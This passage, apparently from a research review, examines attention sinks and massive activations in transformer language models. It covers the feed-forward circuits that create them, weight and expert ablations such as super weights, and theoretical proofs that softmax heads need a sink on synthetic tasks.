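| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | high |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | high |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | low |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | low |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | low |

Mao's team concludes that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately meets the assumption, but they set no cutoff, and the DeepSeek model comes nearly as close. In Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU removes more than 80% of the vector's length, so the approximation clearly fails. Sun and colleagues derived the approximation for LLaMA-2-7B and said that other models differ in the details.

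The squaring itself survives without the assumption. Mao's theorem takes any input to the block, holds every dimension but one fixed, and lets dimension i grow to a large value t. The gate value of unit j is then t times its weight on dimension i, written g_ji, plus a constant that stops mattering as t grows. If g_ji is positive, SiLU passes the value through and the unit's output grows like t² · g_ji · u_ji. If g_ji is negative, SiLU shuts the unit off. Adding the units up gives

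F(x) = t² · Σ_j α_j ω_j + smaller terms

where ω_j is the column of the down matrix for unit j, scaled to length 1, and α_j is g_ji · u_ji times the column's original length, or zero for the units that are off. If t is large and negative, the units with negative g_ji are on instead, which is why the trigger has a fixed sign in each model.

This holds for every dimension of every such block, so it cannot by itself explain why one dimension is special. The coefficients α_j explain the difference. For dimension 894 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single unit, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of their squares. No other of the model's 2,048 dimensions has coefficients this concentrated. The output therefore has almost exactly the shape of that unit's column, which is nearly all zeros apart from a few large entries. In the other five models, two or three columns of similar shape together give the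 output its shape. For LLaMA-2-7B, these are columns 10411 and 7890, the second of which belongs to the unit that Li's team had singled out.

Mao's team tested the trigger on sequences of five random tokens. In one example, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". Its value in dimension 894 at the input to the block was 8.8, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0. The first token's other dimensions were all below 2 in magnitude. The team then replaced the token inputs with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that one number was usually far larger than the others. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest number into dimension 894, but not when they swapped it into dimension 0 or 1742. A distribution with a heavier tail, and so a larger maximum, raised the peak output from about 40 to about 400.

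A test on real sentences complicates the claim that this dimension controls the event. The team overwrote the first token's value in dimension 894 and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. At the original value of 8.8, the token received an average share of 0.89 over ten sentences. The share stayed at that level for every value tested down to −2.5 and dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this dimension, so giving the first token an ordinary value left its sink intact. A strongly negative value can switch the sink off and a large positive one can set off massive activations from random input, but something else in the first token's vector must also contribute. The trigger is probably a direction that lies mostly but not entirely along one coordinate, which would bring Mao's result close to Sun's.

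The claim that all the affected dimensions share one trigger direction is also in dispute. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) computed the eigenvectors for a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama-style model they had trained. The typical cosine between the eigenvectors of two massive dimensions was 0.53, against 0.46 for ordinary dimensions. The massive dimensions stood out because their leading eigenvalue was larger and more dominant. However, the team averaged the cosines over all layers, while Sun's claim concerns only the few blocks where the jump happens. They also counted a dimension as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median. The two results may therefore describe different sets of dimensions in different blocks.

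There is less disagreement about where the jump happens. Sun's and Shi's teams both place it in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. Shi's team places it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, but Mao's team finds it in layer 2 of the DeepSeek model in the table, which is a further-trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The teams use different criteria, and Shi's team notes that in Llama-3.1 the normalised vector of this token keeps growing after the layer they picked.

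### Why the value stays

An extreme value stays in the running sum until some block subtracts it. Sun's team found that the middle blocks' contributions to the affected dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this, while Qwen2.5-14B spreads the cancellation over its last four layers. The unusually large quadratic forms appear only in the blocks that create or cancel the extreme values.

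The arithmetic of addition explains how a value can persist but not why dozens of blocks in between leave it alone, since any of them could learn to subtract it. Mukhopadhyay's team looked for the reason in the weights, in three Llama-style models and a Qwen3 model with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters. For each matrix that takes in the hidden state, they compared the squared weights attached to one dimension with the average over all dimensions. If r is that ratio, the score is

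1 / (1 + r)

An average dimension scores 0.5, and one that has no effect on the matrix's output scores 1. In its highest-scoring layer, a massive dimension typically scored 0.70 to 0.78 for the value matrices, 0.63 to 0.66 for the query matrices and 0.59 to 0.66 for the gate and up matrices. Nearly every massive dimension scored higher than nearly every other dimension. The matrices that write to the hidden state showed no such gap, and both kinds of block kept adding more to the massive dimensions than to others.

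The team calls this read-blindness. A block that hardly responds to a coordinate can't correct it, and nothing prevents the block from adding to it. But "blindness" overstates the effect. A score of 0.75 means that the squared weights are a third of the average, so the weights are a little over half the usual size. At a token where the coordinate is hundreds of times larger than the others, it would still have a big influence on the result. The late blocks that cancel the values also show that a network can respond to these tokens when training favors it.

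To test whether any one matrix was essential, the team retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model with either the value matrices or the gate and up matrices constrained so that they could not ignore any dimension. Massive activations still formed in both cases, and the unconstrained matrices still ignored them. Their peak fell from 2,270 to about 2,100 with the value matrices constrained and to 681 with the gate and up matrices frozen. Freezing also stopped those matrices from learning anything, which may explain part of the second drop. The models were small and trained on 5 billion tokens, far fewer than any released model of this kind.

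Some models do remove the values partway through. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models in which most layers use linear attention, which reduces computation by replacing the softmax over all past tokens with a running summary. When ordinary attention layers are rare, such as one for every 24 linear ones, massive activations appear as isolated spikes just before each ordinary layer. As ordinary layers become more frequent, the spikes join into the familiar plateau. This happens only at the sink tokens. In a standard model, every layer has softmax attention, so a value would persist in the same way whether every layer used it or no layer could remove it.

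### From a large value to a constant vector

The next attention block receives the hidden state after RMSNorm. If a token's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, with one value of 1,000 and all others of magnitude 1, its root-mean-square is √(1,004,095 / 4,096), or about 15.66. RMSNorm therefore reduces the outlier to 63.9 and the others to 0.064. No normalized coordinate can exceed √4,096 = 64, so the outlier is already near its maximum. Raising the original value from 1,000 to 10,000 would leave the normalized outlier at about 64 and shrink the others to 0.0064.

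When a token has two outliers, normalisation keeps the ratio between them and discards their size. LLaMA2-7B has four reported massive activations, in two dimensions at two tokens. Normalisation turns the larger pair, 2,622 and 1,547, into 55.1 and 32.5, and the smaller pair, 802 and 477, into 55.0 and 32.7. If each pair belongs to one token, then a first word and a full stop whose raw values differ more than threefold reach the attention block as practically the same vector. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens after the jump.

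Shi and colleagues found that from layer 7 onwards, the hidden state of Qwen3-4B's first token pointed in nearly the same direction for every text they tested. The texts included questions, mathematical problems and passages of prose, and ranged from about ten tokens to more than a thousand. This consistency would be expected in a model that always begins with the same BOS token, but Qwen3-4B has no such token, so its first token changes with the text.

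These calculations leave out the learned weights of RMSNorm, which greatly shrink the outlier. In the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a value of 1.26 in dimension 2533 after the learned weights, against an average magnitude of 0.0048. That implies a learned weight of only a few hundredths for this dimension. The outlier is still about 260 times the average, so it still determines the vector's direction.

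### A fixed key that many queries match

When only one or two coordinates of the normalised hidden state matter, the token's key is roughly a weighted sum of the key matrix's weights for those coordinates. The key is therefore almost the same for every spike token in every text, while the keys of ordinary tokens vary with content. Mukhopadhyay's team found the key matrices to be the least blind, with scores of 0.53 to 0.59, although a second measure placed the massive dimensions mostly among directions these matrices respond to weakly.

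Whether a head then has a sink depends on its queries. Sun's team reports that in a typical sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in a head without a sink they are about equally far from both. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one head of each kind, made with a method that distorts distances, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Li's team has firmer evidence. For each head in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, they compared the first token's key with the direction that the head's query matrix amplifies most. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly 100% of tokens had a query whose dot product with that key was positive.

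One key can't always attract many different queries. If two tokens had exactly opposite hidden states, any key that attracted one would repel the other. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves when one key can attract all the queries. The hidden states of the tokens that attend to the sink must all lie on one side of some plane through the origin, and so must the differences between the sink's hidden state and those of the other tokens. The paper reports that, in the models it measured, the hidden states in the inner layers allow any head to form a sink.

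In Qwen3-4B, as in LLaMA2-7B, strong sinks follow the massive activation, but Shi's team also found a strong sink in layer 7 itself, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that creates the extreme values. They attribute it to a direction already present in the hidden state. If so, the constant direction can attract attention before it becomes massive, and the feed-forward block strengthens a sink that already exists. Sun's derivation omits the position encoding, which in Llama models rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so it doesn't explain how the match persists over long distances.

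### Why training built the circuit

GPT-2 also forms a first-token sink, but through a quite different circuit from the one in Llama models. It adds a learned vector for each position to the input, and its queries include a learned constant, or bias. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to the query bias, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of these weakens the sink, removes it or moves it to another token. Llama models have neither the learned position vectors nor the query bias.

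A study that traces finished weights can't show why training produced them. The weights could look the same whether a sink lowers the prediction error or the circuit is a by-product of the optimiser that the heads later came to use. Mao's team says its work does not explain why one dimension rather than another becomes the trigger. Mukhopadhyay's team checked saved copies of its 1.28-billion-parameter model and found that the feed-forward blocks had begun to ignore the future massive dimensions by step 2,300 of 20,000, while the strong amplification became distinct only at step 4,500. The team acknowledges that this order does not establish that the first change caused the second. Even a complete trace would not show that sinks need massive activations, and some models trained with a different normalisation have strong sinks without them.

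## Removing outliers, weights and heads from trained models

Tracing the weights shows how a massive activation arises, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. To test that, researchers overwrite an activation, set a weight to zero or switch off an attention head in a trained model, then compare its perplexity on ordinary text and its test scores with those of the unedited model.

### Zero or the average

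In 2024, Sun and colleagues edited the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B in two ways. They ran each model as far as the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote only those values (at most four in the 7B model and two in the 13B model), and let the remaining layers run as usual. One edit set the values to zero, and the other set each value to its average over 100 sequences of text.

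| Model | Edit | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on the five multiple-choice tests used for the accuracy figures. Both models do no better than that when their massive activations are set to zero, but they perform as well as the unmodified models when those activations are set to their averages instead.

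Sun's team concluded that massive activations work as fixed biases. Replacing the exact value at the first token with an average taken from other texts doesn't make the predictions worse, as it would if later layers relied on that value for information about the text. Only the constant part of the value therefore seems to matter. The edit left the token's other coordinates unchanged, so this result doesn't apply to them.

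The zeroing result is harder to interpret because the edit has two effects. It removes a constant, and it also makes the token's other coordinates much larger in the input to later blocks, since RMSNorm shrinks them when one or two coordinates are extreme. If two dimensions held 2,622 and 1,547 and the rest held 0.2, zeroing the two large values would magnify the others about 240 times. Either effect could cause the damage. As a control, Sun's team zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. But that changes each value by less than 1 instead of by thousands, and it doesn't trigger the rescaling.

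Since LLaMA2's release in 2023, other studies have removed massive activations from Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, usually by editing the weights that produce them. Most also found severe damage. The studies described below didn't repeat the test of replacing the activations with their average values, which is the part of the LLaMA2 experiment that suggests the activations act as constants.

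### Removing a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed one of the nearly seven billion weights in Llama-7B, the 2023 predecessor of LLaMA2-7B. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They call a weight with this effect a super weight.

A super weight can be found by running a single prompt and looking for a feed-forward block whose down matrix has an extreme value in both its input and its output. The position of the input spike identifies a hidden unit, the position of the output spike identifies a dimension, and the candidate is the weight that connects them. In LLaMA2-7B, this weight connects hidden unit 7890 to dimension 2533, the same pair that the tracing studies found by working in the opposite direction. Most of the models examined have no more than three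 super weights, and Phi-3-mini has six.

Size alone doesn't make a weight critical. Zeroing 7,000 of Llama-7B's other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Removing a super weight does damage beyond shrinking the massive activation. Zeroing the weight shrank that activation by 75%. When Yu's team restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy rose only to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, and perplexity stayed above 700. The 42% may be too high, because the restored model's published scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the unedited model's to two decimal places, which is hard to believe of a model this badly damaged. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. A super weight acts on every token, so removing it also disturbs tokens that never had a massive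 activation.

Removing the super weight makes the model put far more probability on common function words and punctuation. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose drastically in all of them. They then zeroed weights in five models for which Yu's team had published no locations, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. But they chose the weights in the second group by size, which Yu's team had already shown to be an unreliable way to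 find super weights, so those models could still have some that nobody has located.

### Massive weights and super experts

In *House of Cards*, Oh's team studied an earlier step in the same feed-forward block. They use the term "massive weights" for the rows of the gate and up matrices that belong to the hidden units responding most strongly to the BOS token. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five units contain about 41,000 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model. When the team zeroed the massive weights, Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters performed no better than guessing.

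Oh's team also did the reverse, zeroing every row of those two matrices except the top five. Accuracy fell from 73% to 71% in Llama-3-8B and from 81% to 76% in the 405-billion-parameter model, but from 80% to 59% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The team takes this as a sign that training concentrates on the massive weights. A more modest reading is that this block mainly contributes the massive activation, and that a model with dozens of other blocks can do without most of this block's other effects.

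Model families differ in how sensitive they are to having units zeroed. Zeroing just the top three units noticeably reduced accuracy in Llama models. Mixtral-8x7B lost considerable accuracy when the top 50 were zeroed, but didn't break down completely.

In a mixture-of-experts model, layers have several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts that create massive activations and made the model skip them whenever the router chose them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such "super experts" among its 6,144 experts. When the model skipped them, its massive activations disappeared and the first token lost around 90% of the attention it had received. Removing three random experts changed average scores by less than 1%.

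The table compares these removals. The studies used different tests and texts, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-7B | 1 weight | 5.67 → 1,211 | 70% → 35% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.08 → infinite | 80% → 26% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 2 weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |
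| *House of Cards* | Llama-3-8B | rows of 5 hidden units | 8.22 → 123 | 73% → 39% |
| *House of Cards* | Llama-3.1-405B | rows of 5 hidden units | 3.61 → 1,135 | 81% → 38% |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 8.70 → 59.9 | 70% → 55% |
| Su and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 experts | 3.84 → 6.23 | 68% → 49% |
| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 3.33 → 5.18 | 76% → 2% |

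Perplexity and accuracy can give very different measures of the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered most of its multiple-choice questions correctly. Such questions only require the model to rank a few fixed answers by probability, and it can still rank the right one first when it can no longer write. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only about half, but its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, fell from 79% to zero. In a perplexity test, the model always continues from correct text, whereas to solve a competition problem it has to continue from pages of its own reasoning. On another set of maths problems, the edited model got stuck repeating itself in nearly every answer.

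In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) tested whether mixture-of-experts models also have super weights. He applied a version of Yu's search to several open models and found candidates in all of them, but only a Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when he zeroed them. Its three critical weights are in the three super experts that Su's team had found. Wesel suspects that the way Qwen3 balances work between experts lets a single expert become indispensable, but he hasn't tested this. The search may also have missed critical weights in the other models, since their activation spikes remained after he zeroed the candidates.

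### Clamping three dimensions in three models

Su's team attributes the collapse to the loss of attention sinks, but skipping an expert changes several things at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of losing the sinks. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tests this more directly by suppressing the massive dimensions and measuring both the sinks and the prediction error.

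Li took the three dimensions with the largest activations in each of three models and clamped them at every layer, either to zero or to their median for that layer. The median is presumably an ordinary value, so both versions remove the massive activations. Li reports one set of results without saying which version produced it. For comparison, Li also clamped three random dimensions. The loss in the table is the model's average prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

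| Model | Attention to first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink depends on the three massive dimensions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, clamping the massive dimensions left the sinks in place but still severely damaged the models. Massive activations must therefore do something in those two models besides maintaining the sink.

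After the clamp, the heads in Llama-3-8B appear to have lost nearly all their selectivity, not just their sinks. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose to 3.84, close to the 3.88 that perfectly even attention would give on texts of 128 tokens, the length Li used. Li describes the effect as surgical because attention from each token to itself and to the token before it hardly changed (from 0.047 to 0.044 and from 0.046 to 0.040). But a head that spread its attention evenly over everything in view would give similar averages, 0.042 on the token itself and 0.035 on the previous one, along with 0.042 on the first token. The loss of 14.1 is also worse than the 11.8 that would come from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens.

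Li attributes the difference between the models to their architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating whole queries and keys. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's average and adds a learned offset. GPT-2's sink relies on position vectors and a query bias, which fits this account. But the only RMSNorm model is about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate normalisation as the cause. Li also used only eight sequences of text.

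*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported a milder effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. Removing the single largest dimension only slightly reduced accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems. Removing one dimension may not be enough to cause a large drop. If a second massive value remains at the first token, it still dominates the vector after normalisation, so the key can stay nearly constant.

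The same paper ran the equivalent experiment on LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, not strictly from left to right. Dimension 3848 of this model is an outlier that is large at every position and up to five times the size of the next largest outlier. Removing it made the model repeat the same tokens whatever the prompt. Outlier dimensions can therefore be as critical as massive activations, at least in this model.

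### Weakening a sink and removing it

Shi and colleagues tried a graded alternative to all-or-nothing zeroing in Qwen3-4B. In every layer after the massive activation forms, they zeroed some of the first token's coordinates in the input to the attention block, starting with the dimensions that have the largest RMSNorm weights. They left the other tokens and the running sum unchanged.

A model already fine-tuned to follow instructions averaged 64.4% accuracy on five tests without the mask, 64.9% with a tenth of the coordinates masked, and 64.6% with seven tenths masked. Masking all the coordinates cut accuracy to 37.9%. Attention maps still showed a sink after partial masking, but a weaker one. Shi's team concludes that the model benefits from a weaker sink but does worse without one.

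The second half of that conclusion has much better support than the first. A gain of half a point or less is small, and the choice of coordinates matters, since masking random dimensions or those with the largest activations did substantial harm. The harm from full masking also varied. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the same model scored 20.9% on the GSM8K maths test with every coordinate masked and 20.3% with none, but full masking lowered its score on the harder MATH-500 from 43% to 38%.

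Full masking also doesn't completely remove the sink. A token whose coordinates are all zero has a key and a value of zero, so its logit is always zero and it adds nothing to the output. It still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as the extra 1 that Evan Miller proposed in 2023. The token can therefore still absorb spare attention, but the heads can no longer adjust its logit.

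### Switching off heads

If a head with a strong sink is performing a no-op, deleting its output should barely affect the model's performance. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each input, they scored every head, zeroed the outputs of heads whose scores passed a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

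They compared 12 ways of choosing the heads, including the usual sink measure (the average attention to the first token) and measures based on the entropy of the attention weights, the length of the value vectors or the length of the head's output. The best overall was the average length of a head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer. It ranked first in eight of the models and in the top three in 13. The sink measure missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average, because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several tokens whose value vectors are all near zero.

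It makes sense that the output's length works best, because zeroing a short vector changes the hidden state very little. This also means that attention to the first token is only an indirect sign of an idle head. The approach doesn't save computation as it stands, because it requires computing a head's output before measuring its length.

The set of idle heads also changes with the input. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code from GitHub. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that zeroing such a head leaves the loss unchanged on text where the head is dormant, but can raise the loss on other text. The 12% therefore refers to heads that are idle on a given input, and doesn't show that a fixed 12% of heads could be deleted permanently.

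### Damage shows reliance, not necessity

All these edits put a model in a state that did not occur in training. The later layers of Llama-3-8B were trained with the first token's constant vector present, so they may fail without it, even if a model that never developed such a vector would predict text just as well.

Shi and colleagues found that masking all of the first token's coordinates in the finished model lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the full mask in place, accuracy was only 2.2 points below that of the model fine-tuned without one. Most of the damage came from the mismatch between the edit and the trained weights, and a fairly short period of training repaired it. The remaining 2.2-point gap could be a lasting effect of losing the vector, or it could shrink with more training.

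Some models, such as OLMo-2-7B, have no massive activations under the standard definition, which also suggests that a model can do without them. To measure how their absence affects a model, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, for instance by clipping large values in one model from the start of training.

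## Proofs and small synthetic tasks

Unlike edits to a finished model, a proof can show whether a differently trained model would need attention sinks, because it covers every possible setting of the weights. But the model and its task have to be simple enough to analyse. Theorists have offered two main reasons why sinks might be useful: a head with nothing to add needs somewhere harmless to put its attention (the no-op argument), and a deep model needs to limit how much attention blends its tokens together (the over-mixing argument).

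### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, makes the no-op argument with a limit. Suppose that none of the k tokens in view suits a head, and all its logits fall together towards minus infinity. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so each weight stays at 1/k and the head outputs the plain average of all k value vectors. With Miller's extra 1 in the denominator, the weights become

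e^(z_j) / (1 + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k))

and all of them go to zero. For 100 tokens with logits of −10, the weights add up to 1 under the usual softmax and to about 0.0045 under Miller's version. Miller ran no experiments and invited readers to do so.

Bondarenko and colleagues use the same idea to explain large activations. A head needs a wide gap between its logits to approach a true no-op. Normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the attention block, so the previous feed-forward block must output very large values to produce that gap. Because a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, some training signal to widen the gap always remains, and the outliers keep growing.

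However, once a single coordinate dominates the hidden state, its value after RMSNorm is already close to the maximum, so making the original coordinate ten times larger would barely increase the normalised value. The argument can explain why a large value forms, but not why it should grow far beyond the size needed to dominate the hidden state.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that usually has little effect. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector in the text and the BOS token has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to BOS.

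That head uses a sink to do nothing, but there might be other ways. For example, a head could spread its attention over tokens whose value vectors cancel out, or give every token a short value vector.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) rules out these alternatives for one task, modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. Each input is a sequence of vectors that starts with a fixed BOS token and has one trigger token at a random later position. Three coordinates mark whether a token is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates, at least two, hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the BOS token. At every other position it must output zero.

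The theorem covers models with one layer and one attention head. Let η be the model's worst error over all inputs and positions. For any threshold below 1, a model with a small enough η must give the BOS token an attention weight above that threshold at every non-trigger position, on all but a tiny share of inputs.

The proof works by contradiction. Let V be the matrix that turns a token's vector into what the head would output if it gave that token all its attention. The output at position i is

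a_i1 V x_1 + a_i2 V x_2 + … + a_ii V x_i

where the a's are attention weights. The BOS token can attend only to itself and its target is zero, so V x_1 has length at most η. Attending to it is therefore harmless.

If position 2 isn't the trigger, the output there has only two terms. Their sum and the BOS term each have length at most η, so the other term has length at most 2η. Later positions have more terms, but large ones can't cancel each other, because the model must also be accurate when the same tokens appear in shorter sequences with nothing to cancel them, and adding tokens to a softmax only lowers the weights already there. Ran-Milo uses this to show that each ordinary token's term has length at most 4η at every non-trigger position.

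Suppose there is no sink, so that on a sizeable fraction of inputs some ordinary token receives a weight of at least γ. Then V maps that token's vector to one of length at most 4η/γ. Since the content varies continuously, V must do this to a range of tokens, including two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and are otherwise identical.

If each of them sits between the BOS token and a trigger t, the correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ. But V nearly erases both z and z′, so both of the model's outputs are close to multiples of the single vector V t. The multiple can change with the attention weights, but that only moves the output along one line. With two or more content coordinates, at least one has changes that the model can't reproduce this way. The model's error therefore can't be small, which contradicts the starting assumption.

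The head uses the same V at every position, so V can't suppress a token at ordinary positions and still output it at the trigger. The attention weights have to change instead. At later positions, the head must also give the trigger little weight, because V t has to be long for the output at the trigger to be right. This weight can be at most 4η/(1 − 2η), or about 4% if η is 0.01.

### What the theorem depends on

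Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention can do the task without a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero, keeps positive ones and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. In the construction, the score is 1 when the trigger attends to any non-BOS token and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of non-BOS tokens gives the exact mean at the trigger and exactly zero elsewhere, and BOS never receives any weight. The division is part of the design because ReLU attention doesn't compute averages by itself.

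The proof needs only two properties of the softmax: the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and an extra token never raises the weight of an existing one. The theorem doesn't apply to Miller's version of the softmax, which lacks the first property, or to gated attention, which can shrink the output after the softmax.

The task also determines where the sink forms, because exactly one token has no content and the head can ignore that token's value without hurting performance. The proof therefore does more to support the claim that a head needs a harmless place to put its attention than to explain why the sink in real models forms on the first token, which is often an ordinary word.

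The conclusion no longer holds when the layer has two heads. The first head can average all tokens except BOS at every position. The second can do the same with the sign reversed, except at the trigger, where it attends to BOS and adds nothing. The two outputs then cancel everywhere except at the trigger, where the first head's average is the right answer. Neither head attends to BOS at any ordinary position, and a softmax can approximate these attention patterns as closely as desired. Real layers have dozens of heads and a feed-forward block that could also cancel unwanted output.

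For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves the weaker result that, on nearly all inputs with the trigger at position 3 or later, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more ordinary positions. These models have one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, and each layer replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it. The proof also weakens quickly with depth. If every layer leaves at least a tenth of the second token's attention on itself, the combined share after D layers may be as small as 0.1^D. For 32 layers, the argument would apply only to models with errors of around 10^−32 or less.

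In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, a trained one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention on the BOS token at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU model put almost none there. Sinks also formed in every head of a model with two layers and two heads per layer. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, most heads shown had a sink, but at least one didn't. The theorem doesn't cover these multi-layer models because they had residual connections and several heads per layer. They may have formed sinks because training finds that solution most easily, even if solutions without sinks exist.

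### How training strengthens a sink

Guo, Pai and colleagues studied that training process in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, using a task with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities based on how often letter pairs occur in Shakespeare. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that "t", "e" or space, so "ht" continues with "h".

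In a model with one attention head and one feed-forward block, the head handled the copying and the feed-forward block handled the other predictions. Switching off the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. At the three trigger characters, the head attended to the character to be copied. Everywhere else it attended to the BOS token, which had the smallest value vector. Guo's team calls the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. Their example from a real model is a Llama-2-7B head that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

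The model had learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but the BOS token's logits kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after that. To explain this, Guo's team analysed a simplified version in which the feed-forward block already predicts ordinary characters perfectly. Anything the head adds there is noise. If the BOS token has logit α and the others have logit 0, the noise from the others is roughly proportional to e^(−α) once α is large. The extra loss grows with the square of the noise, and its slope has the same form, which gives

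dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), so α ≈ ½ log t

where t is training time. The logit never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. Training 100 times as long raises it by about 2.3 and cuts the noise to a tenth.

This calculation assumes that the BOS token's value vector is harmless. The other half of the theorem holds the logits fixed and lets the value vector change. If the logits are large, the value vector moves towards one whose entries are all equal, which has no effect on this model's predictions. A random starting vector with 64 entries shrinks to about an eighth of its length in the process. A harmless value vector therefore makes it useful to attend to the BOS token, and heavy attention to that token moves its value vector towards a harmless one. Saved copies of OLMo-7B show both trends, though this doesn't establish that each drives the other.

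Guo et al. note that the theorem also allows solutions with equally low loss and no sink. The analysis rests on different assumptions from Ran-Milo's, so the two results don't conflict. Guo's simplified model treats the other tokens' combined contribution as the same at every position, so a fixed BOS value vector can cancel it. In Ran-Milo's task the content varies, so no fixed vector can cancel it. Although solutions without a sink exist in Guo's setting, the trained models still developed large BOS logits.

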